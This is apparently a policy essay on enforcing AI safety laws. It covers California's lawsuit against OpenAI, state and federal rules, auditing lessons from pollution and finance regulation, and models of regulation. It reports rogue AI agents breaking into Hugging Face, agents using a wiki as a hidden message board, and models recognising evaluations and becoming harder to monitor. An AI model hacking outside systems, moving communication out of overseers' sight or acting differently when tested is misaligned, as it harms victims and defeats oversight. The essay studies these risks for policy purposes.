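California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

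The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't list SB 53 among the laws on its first page. SB 53 could still play a role, because a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. It also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even when a company has no incident to report. But the older laws suit the case better, since they don't require 50 casualties or proof that a model was deceptive. Those laws remain available because SB 53 states that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law.

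Bonta wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models. He is also seeking modest fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines for both defendants would total $400,000. The court might count them differently, and OpenAI hasn't yet had a chance to answer the allegations in court.

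The gap between 27 and 80 is the best evidence so far of how much the public doesn't hear. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because most of the incidents may have been minor. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

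The state had financial reasons to be lenient. The L.A. Times reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. European governments in a similar position were reluctant to punish their car makers. Bonta may have acted partly because the incident was already famous. Hugging Face had strong reasons to announce the intrusion and the skills to detect it, whereas a small business or a school might never have noticed. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

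### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

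The proposal looks like a sincere response to a frightening event, but it also suits OpenAI. The company had already promised to tighten its own testing, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. The proposal is also fairly narrow. It would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board, unless they had compromised confidential information there.

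Newsom has since signed an executive order to speed up state oversight of AI. The order also calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, don't think legislation can keep up. In September they asked the leading developers to agree among themselves on a safe pace of development, with outside verification. They described this as an addition to government action.

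Two California proposals from 2025 addressed the lack of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier, as European car makers could when they chose who tested their engines. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, though the register would help only if someone removed bad auditors from it.

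### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has tried to restrict these laws since before SB 53 passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

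An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, a court, or an agency with authority from Congress can set one aside. The FCC's authority to do so is doubtful, since Congress created it to regulate communications rather than AI models. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the FCC's inquiry within days of the order, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). But even a weak threat of preemption can influence how ambitious a legislature makes its next bill.

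So far, the three states have copied one another closely enough that a developer can use much the same paperwork in each, though companies can fairly object to fifty different sets of rules. SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal system of incident reporting in place of its own. A federal law that replaced the state rules with equally strong national ones could serve the public better, because more officials could work on the national rules. If Congress only cancelled the state rules, developers would be rid of them in one vote instead of having to defeat them state by state.

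In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Other members have proposed limits on state laws. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the large developers immediately.

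The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a White House accord on 29 September that commits them to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms go further than SB 53 on audits, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. If a large developer wrote the same promises into its California framework, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time it broke one.

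## What separates the rules that held from those that weakened

A rule on factory smoke, car exhaust or bank capital protects people only if somebody can detect a violation and has the power and a reason to act on it. The table compares twelve environmental, trade and financial rules on these points. An ally has "its own stake" if it would lose money, jobs or bargaining power when the rule weakened. Environmental groups don't meet that test, although they often did more than anyone else to keep a rule working.

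| Rule | Where it lost force | Who could detect a violation | Who could start enforcement | Automatic penalty | Ally with its own stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air toxics, 1970–1990 | Rule-writing | EPA, largely with firms' data | EPA, though groups could sue for rules | No | None | Seven limits in twenty years |
| US air toxics after 1990 | Rule-writing, then presidential exemptions | Anyone, if EPA missed a deadline; EPA and states, for emissions | EPA, states and citizens | Only a default for late rules | None | Dozens of rules, many late, and 202 plants later exempt |
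| Acid rain | Nowhere, until stricter rules replaced the market | EPA, from chimney monitors | Nobody had to | Yes | Owners of spare allowances | Held |
| EU diesel limits before 2017 | Monitoring | Researchers with portable equipment | The authority that had approved the car | No | None | Weak on the road |
| EU diesel limits after 2017 | Rule-writing, mostly reversed later | National authorities, the Commission, independent laboratories | National authorities and, from 2020, the Commission | No | None | Mostly held |
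| Labour rules with Guatemala | Weak from the start, because of their design | Workers and unions | The US government | No | American unions | Failed |
| Labour rules with Mexico | Nowhere so far | Workers and unions | The US government | No, but early pressure on a plant's imports | American and independent Mexican unions | Held so far |
| Volcker Rule | Rule-writing and amendment | Examiners with confidential data | Regulators | No | None | Partly held |
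| Bankers' bonuses | Rule-writing | Anyone could see that no rule existed | Nobody, without a rule | No | None | Never finished |
| Bank capital | Amendment | Investors and journalists, from quarterly figures | Regulators | No | None | Mostly held |
| Central clearing of swaps | Nowhere | Regulators | Regulators | No | Clearing houses | Held |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Funding, monitoring and penalties | Examiners, helped by customers' complaints | The bureau's director, and states for some conduct | No | Staff union and states | Much weaker since 2025 |

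In all five cases that held or mostly held, someone other than the regulated firm could establish a violation fairly easily. EPA could read a chimney monitor, and a regulator could check whether a swap had gone through a clearing house. But outside evidence was not always enough. Guatemalan workers knew which employers had ignored court orders, but the agreement with Guatemala required further proof that was hard to get. American consumers sent the bureau millions of complaints, but its director could decline to act.

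Three of the five rules that held had an ally with its own stake, but so did the Guatemala complaint and the consumer bureau. American unions supported the workers under both trade agreements. They got results in Mexico, where a petition triggers a 30-day deadline and the US government can act against a single factory. Allies seem to help most when the law gives them a process they can start.

### The limits of comparing twelve cases

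These cases aren't a random sample, because scholars, auditors and parliaments had already written about them, usually because something had gone very wrong or unusually well. A rule that weakened slowly and only partly would attract less attention. The cases also aren't independent, since five come wholly or partly from the Dodd-Frank Act and two from one section of the Clean Air Act.

Changes in the party in power explain some of the outcomes better than the number of beneficiaries does. Consumers were as dispersed in 2024 as in 2025, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collapsed only in 2025. The cost of compliance matters too. Only the acid rain programme had a fully automatic penalty, but cheap low-sulphur coal also made its limits unexpectedly easy to meet, so these cases don't show how much the penalty contributed. The main problem with the 1970 duty on toxic pollutants was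 its drafting, and EPA would have hesitated to apply it however well the public had organised.

The twelve cases cover at most 12 of the 128 ways that the four features in the table and these three rival causes could combine, even if each took only two values. Better evidence comes from rules that changed while the industry and the pollutants stayed much the same. EPA wrote far more toxics limits after the 1990 reform than before it, and new diesels became much cleaner after the 2017 reform. But each reform changed several things at once, so the two are better evidence that design matters than of which part of the design mattered most.

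### Many beneficiaries, few targets

Having many beneficiaries and having few targets affect enforcement differently, though writers on regulation often treat them as a single condition. Dispersed beneficiaries weaken the demand for enforcement, whoever the targets are. Having few targets strengthens resistance to the rule but also makes monitoring cheaper.

In the smoke example, any one of the five firms would pay for the whole $15 million campaign against enforcement. If the industry's yearly cost of $1 billion fell on 5,000 firms instead, at $200,000 each, the same campaign would be worth only $20,000 to each firm, and at least 750 would have to contribute. The public hasn't changed, but the firms now have a collective action problem too.

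The regulator's costs, by contrast, rise with the number of firms. If a thorough yearly check costs $100,000 per firm, checking five firms costs $500,000 and checking 5,000 costs $500 million, half of what the rule itself costs the industry. The acid rain programme began with 110 power stations, so it could have a monitor in every chimney. No regulator could watch thousands of small workshops so closely.

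Regulators don't always use the advantage of having only a few firms to police. Europe had only a few large car makers, but the authorities left an unrealistic laboratory test in place for years. Having few firms to police also helps less when violations are hard to observe, as with speculative trading by banks.

Rules that regulate many people can also meet strong opposition. The drivers who defeated EPA's parking rules in the 1970s didn't need a trade association, because they could vote. Compliance with a law aimed at a few firms is fairly easy to check, but the law is hard to defend politically. It makes sense for legislators to set up compliance checks while the public is still paying attention, and to choose checks that don't depend on continued attention.

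### Who pays the pollution auditor

The best evidence that better monitoring can partly replace an organised public comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An outside auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends the results to the board.

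The plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, then worth roughly $480. Properly auditing a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. On paper, an auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report, but the board thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

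The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

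Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for particles from boiler chimneys were especially clear.

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

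About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system increased the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

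The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the most severe penalties if an audit was honest. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. When pollution was below one and a half times the limit, under 10 per cent were. More accurate information changed what plants did mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

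The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For instance, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that auditors and the people checking them might collude if the system ran longer.

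Gujarat adopted only part of what the researchers had tested. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial, the board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed a court's permission, which came in 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random, and plants paid a fixed fee. In 2019 the board still hadn't started the repeat measurements, an important part of the reform. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

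India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that call for auditors to be assigned at random but leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" as part of an auditor's work, so companies may still choose their own auditors in some cases. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters wherever a law requires outside audits, as Illinois's law on frontier AI does.

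### Lawsuits by citizens

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. Two other Indian states later considered a version of the reformed scheme, but neither had changed its rules by 2019. 3ie attributes this partly to the lack of a court order or an existing group of auditors to build on in either state.

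Many American environmental laws let citizens sue a polluter if the government hasn't already done so. The Clean Water Act makes this fairly easy, because plants have to report their own discharges and those reports are often enough to prove a violation. Any fine goes to the Treasury, but a court can make the losing company pay the group's lawyers. A small organisation can therefore bring a case that would otherwise cost far more than any of its members stood to gain.

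Citizen suits work best when a court has something simple to check, such as a reported discharge or a missed deadline for EPA's toxics rules. They give the public much less influence over what a technical rule contains.

Citizens also have to persuade a court that they have a right to sue. American judges usually require plaintiffs to show that they were personally harmed, which is hard when the harm is a slightly higher risk for millions of people. Firms can also go to court, and may use weak enforcement as a reason to abolish a rule. Gujarat's industries asked the High Court to end the audit requirement, arguing in part that the board wasn't following up on the reports, but they lost.

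### Who exposes corporate fraud

A lawsuit needs evidence, and the people harmed seldom have it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, read about 800 news articles per case to trace who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with the first disclosure, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

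Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, while the media and regulators from outside finance exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed 10 per cent, the SEC 7 per cent, and shareholders, who had their own money at risk, only 3 per cent. Employees and industry regulators come across the relevant information in their ordinary work, whereas an outsider has to look for it.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. A person who reports that a company has defrauded the American government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $46.7 million on average. Such cases are especially common in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other features of the industries,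 although health care may still differ in ways they couldn't measure.

Legal protection seems to have helped less. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. A 2002 law added protection for whistleblowers, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, as an honest auditor in Gujarat might have. But auditors' share of the discoveries rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new accounting standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

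The study can include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, and most of these companies settled without admitting anything. The reward is also difficult to copy in other fields, because a fraud against the government leaves money to recover and share, while a skipped safety test may leave only a fine. A small fine would pay for only a small reward.

### A formal role for public-interest groups

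Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more permanent arrangement, which they called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted regulators to start by persuading firms to comply, because cooperation is cheaper than punishment and often works better. But firms can more easily capture regulators who cooperate closely with them. Tripartism would therefore give a public-interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat at its negotiations with the firm, and the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court. If the regulator made too lenient a deal, the group would know and could bring its own case.

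The right to take part in rulemaking does little for a group that can't afford to use it, as was clear when Europe designed its on-road test for cars. The proposal would therefore probably need public money for engineers and lawyers, which the government could later cut as easily as an inspection budget.

The firm might also win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite's safeguard was competition, so that a group too friendly with the industry could lose its place to a rival. But competition might reward the group that sounded toughest, even if it blocked sensible compromises. Firms would also worry about trade secrets, and people who disagreed with the group could fairly ask who had chosen it to speak for them. A union can answer that better than most groups, because its members can vote out its leaders. The idea is promising but has much less direct evidence behind it than the audit reforms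 in Gujarat.

### When dispersed interests win

Some scholars doubt that dispersed interests usually lose. In *Public Interest Regulation*, the legal scholar Croley (2000) examines the steps in the theory that they do. According to that theory, interest groups give legislators votes and money in return for favourable rules. But agencies write most of the rules and have no use for campaign contributions. The exchange therefore works only if legislators can make agencies comply, for instance by threatening their budgets or powers. If legislators have little control over agencies, an industry's donations buy much less than the theory assumes.

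Croley gives more weight to what officials believe and the procedures they follow. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. Officials who want to act against a powerful industry can use that process to build a strong public case. His examples include the EPA's 1990s limits on ozone and particles, which the agency adopted despite determined opposition, and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco.

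The FDA's tobacco rule also shows how such victories can be undone. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that the FDA had no authority to make the rule, and Congress didn't grant that authority until 2009. Croley distinguishes between whether regulators aim to benefit the public and whether they succeed.

EPA followed the same procedure for its toxics rules as for the ozone limits, but it mostly weakened the toxics rules after comments. Publicity is a likely reason, since the ozone limits became a national controversy while major newspapers ignored most of the toxics rules. Procedure probably helps the public most when enough people are watching that officials can gain from fighting industry.

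The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues more broadly in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that legitimacy matters more than organisation, drawing on consumer credit, retailing, medicines and farming in several countries. Politicians tend to distrust an industry that asks for a favour, so firms need allies who can plausibly speak for the public. A cause with wide appeal can attract activists, officials and even companies without the public organising. This resembles Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, but in Trumbull's account the Baptists' legitimacy is the scarcer resource. His argument would help explain why small banks were more effective than Wall Street at loosening the Dodd-Frank Act in 2018.

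Trumbull's argument applies better to open political contests than to much of implementation, because a company needs a respectable public reason to seek a law's repeal but only has to convince a technical committee to get a generous allowance for measurement error. His cases and Croley's are enough to refute the claim that dispersed interests always lose, but they can't show how often those interests win, because both scholars also chose their examples.

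### Capture is easier to allege than to prove

Carpenter and Moss object to how scholars infer industry influence from outcomes. One of their examples is the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and concluded that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. But the limits might also have survived because the public supported them or because American laws are hard to change. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income. Anyone who looks for winners will therefore find some, whether or not they helped shape the rule.

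They think the old Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven case of capture in the United States, but even there they find incomplete evidence that airlines deliberately caused the harmful policy. Contributors to their book examined other agencies and found industry influence in some of them, but also many limits on it.

Few of the twelve rules in the table would meet their standard. The best evidence concerns a different part of Dodd-Frank, the section on banks' riskier swaps. Citigroup's suggestions appeared in most lines of a bill to undo that section, which shows the bank's intent and effort but not how much the public lost.

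A mistaken diagnosis of capture can lead to the wrong remedy. Stricter limits on lobbying wouldn't have given EPA a duty it could carry out in 1970 or stopped a new director from dropping the consumer bureau's cases in 2025. Carpenter and Moss worry most about people who treat any sign of industry influence as a reason to abolish a rule. If lobbying has cut a rule's annual public benefit from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, abolishing the rule would lose the remaining $1.2 billion a year.

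## What the pattern predicts for AI safety rules

The older cases suggest how regulators and developers will behave under the new AI laws, whose results are not yet known. Each prediction below includes a result that would count against it if it happened by the end of 2028.

### Six predictions

| Prediction | Older case behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators act more often on missing documents than on unsafe conduct | American citizen suits, which work best over a missed deadline or a reported discharge | Most fines and orders concern poor testing, weak security or loss of control |
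| Officials or legislators narrow developers' duties while AI incidents are out of the news | The 2018 relief for mid-sized American banks | A long quiet period with no narrowing, or a major narrowing soon after an incident |
| Auditors whom developers choose and pay report fewer problems than independent ones | Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Independent repeat tests find no more problems than the developers' auditors did |
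| Regulators' staff can't keep up with the developers | The European Commission's shortage of engineers before the diesel scandal | Regulators can repeat a developer's main safety tests without its help |
| Investigations follow publicised incidents | Volkswagen, and the seafood reports that led Congress to tighten the forced labour ban | Several major cases begin with routine checks or confidential reports |
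| Copyright duties get firmer enforcement than safety duties | Mexican labour cases, which American unions had their own reasons to pursue | The Commission penalises safety violations at least as often and as heavily |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether enforcement focuses on documents rather than conduct. Many of the Commission's first requests concerned missing training summaries, but its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned conduct, as does California's lawsuit against OpenAI. As of early December 2026, there had been no fines.

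An open letter to EU leaders suggests why officials might end up concentrating on paperwork. Its supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Anyone can see that a risk report is missing, but telling whether a report is true takes access and expertise. The supporters therefore ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

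European governments weakened the diesel limits only forty days after the Volkswagen scandal broke, which counts against the prediction that rules weaken in quiet periods. The AI evidence fits a little better. Legislators removed audits from California's bill and cut the penalties in New York's in 2025, before any widely reported case of a developer losing control of its agents. But those changes came before the laws took effect, so they provide little evidence about implementation. Since the Hugging Face break-in, nobody has narrowed the developers' duties, and OpenAI has asked California to extend them. But a few months of heavy news coverage can't test what happens when the coverage stops. Narrowing could also be easy to miss. For example, the Commission could issue guidance that a month is not an "undue delay" in reporting an incident, without changing the text of the AI Act.

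Nobody seems to have tested whether the prediction about auditors holds for AI developers. Illinois could test it, because its law requires outside safety audits. The state could have a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Without repeat tests, a clean report could mean either that the model is safe or that the auditor was reluctant to report problems.

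The early evidence on staffing supports the prediction. In July 2026 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people in the EU's AI Office worked on enforcement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced AI chips, has had similar trouble. Both parties have often supported the controls, but Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Congress hasn't given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly and that it relies on outdated computer systems. Headcount alone is still a poor measure, because an office could double its staff and remain unable to run a difficult test.

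Both California's lawsuit and the Commission's November questions followed incidents that the press had covered. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because there was so much coverage in the second half of 2026 that almost any investigation would have followed some of it. Incidents that stayed out of the news would provide a better test. The prediction is wrong if regulators learn through confidential reports about the 50 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly didn't make public, and act on any serious ones.

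The predictions about copyright and documents overlap, because a missing training summary is both a copyright matter and a missing document. The Commission's first requests therefore fit both predictions. One could separate them by watching how the Commission responds when a company fails to produce a safety document. If it acts as quickly as it does over a missing training summary, ease of proof probably matters more than the organisation of rights holders.

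### Who is organised on each side

Developers and their investors have the largest budgets, although they don't all want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 in 2024. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025.

AI firms and their investors also spend on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political spending committee with more than $100 million. The committee supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The campaign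 for regulation therefore depends partly on money from a company the rules regulate.

Safety groups are small but unusually well funded for organisations that speak for a diffuse public. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 worth about $665 million at the time. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the field's research and policy work with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A few rich donors can solve Olson's problem for a while, because the groups don't then have to collect fifteen cents from each of 100 million people. But the groups would be in serious trouble if two or three of those donors lost interest.

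Unions and rights holders are better organised, but they mostly want things other than safety rules. Hollywood actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated books. The settlement is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. Authors had a property right, a court where they could enforce it and lawyers who expected a share of the money, none of which is available to people who face a slightly higher risk of a catastrophe.

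In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. It is easy to agree with a pollster, so the result is weak evidence of how people vote. The elections of November 2026 are better evidence that AI has started to matter to voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times reported and Uuk summarises. But voters who object to data centres because they can raise a town's electricity bills and take up its land may not care whether an AI developer in San Francisco tested its model for biological risks.

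### Where AI may not fit

Several features of AI should make these rules easier to defend than a limit on factory smoke. Some developers support regulation, as Anthropic did with SB 53, which makes it harder for the others to argue that nobody could comply. The incidents of 2026 kept the subject in the news for months, although Downs would have expected attention to fade. A company that an AI agent breaks into suffers a large loss of its own, has evidence in its computer logs, and can afford a lawyer. However, many potential victims buy services from the large developers and might prefer to settle privately.

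In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. AI specialists can usually find another job, so they have less to fear from dismissal than most of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study of fraud had. But much of their pay comes in shares, and until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

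Other differences favour the developers. They employ most of the people who understand the newest models, and they control access to those models. They also change their products faster than legislatures can change a definition. Ball notes that developers update some models almost weekly. He also points out that several laws and proposals defined advanced models by thresholds of computing power used in training. Developers then began to improve models with further training after the main run, and some of the resulting "reasoning" models fell below the thresholds even though they were among the most advanced.

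Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so. If that continued for two years, a company could reproduce today's most dangerous capability for a hundredth of the cost, perhaps without crossing a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, the same threshold would cover more ordinary models as the industry grew. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, so that the rules also covered the company's internal practices. The revenue test in California and New York partly takes this approach.

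A safety test is less reliable if the model can recognise it as a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test conversations from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a diesel emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A developer could then pass an honest test with a model that behaves differently in use. According to Uuk, the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

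### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Regulation can also change how companies divide the work of making a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a "generalist", which develops a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

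In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the safety of the finished product. If the generalist brings the model to a safety level of s₀ and the specialist raises it to s₁, their profits are:

generalist's profit = δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

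Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 alone and can still make a profit of 0.04. The generalist's profit rises to 0.2, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

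In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without one. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum of this kind exists for every revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this arrangement without regulation, but once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had promised. Regulation makes both companies keep to it. This gives a company a reason, which Yandle's bootleggers never had, to support a safety rule even if the rule doesn't hurt its competitors.

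Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and both effects appeared again.

The model assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply or withdraw, and that the regulator is not one of the players. It leaves out lobbying, hidden test results and shortages of inspectors. It also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. But a developer may earn nothing by preventing harm to people who never use its product, so without regulation, safety could be much lower than the model implies.

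In this model, a low standard can do harm only if it is enforced. The generalist cuts its spending only because it trusts that the specialist will have to comply. If both companies knew that nobody would enforce the rule, they would act as they did without it, and the product would again reach 0.5. The result is most relevant to proposals that would regulate the uses of AI but not its developers. The EU is temporarily doing nearly the reverse, since it delayed many of its rules for high-risk uses but kept the duties on developers. In one of Laufer and colleagues' numerical examples, rules for the generalist alone made the product slightly safer in all three uses they considered.

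### Whether the press can replace a regulator

The pattern predicts that action follows publicity. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with four groups of players to study how much publicity can achieve by itself. Developers choose whether to pay extra to make their product safe, and regulators choose whether to pay for proper checks. Commentators, who include journalists and other opinion leaders, can investigate or guess. Users can follow the commentators' advice or refuse to use AI at all. Players tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better, so successful strategies tend to spread.

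In one version, the commentators investigate developers. If they expose an unsafe product, nobody adopts it and its developer earns nothing. With the values that Balabanova and colleagues mostly use, a developer earns 4 from an unsafe product that people adopt and 3.5 from a safe one, because safety costs 0.5. Honest reporting cuts the payoff from an unsafe product to 0, so developers behave safely without any regulator. The regulators then stop checking, because they would pay for checks and gain nothing from them.

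This outcome lasts only if investigating is worth the commentators' while. When users follow their advice, the condition is:

c < p·(b + w)

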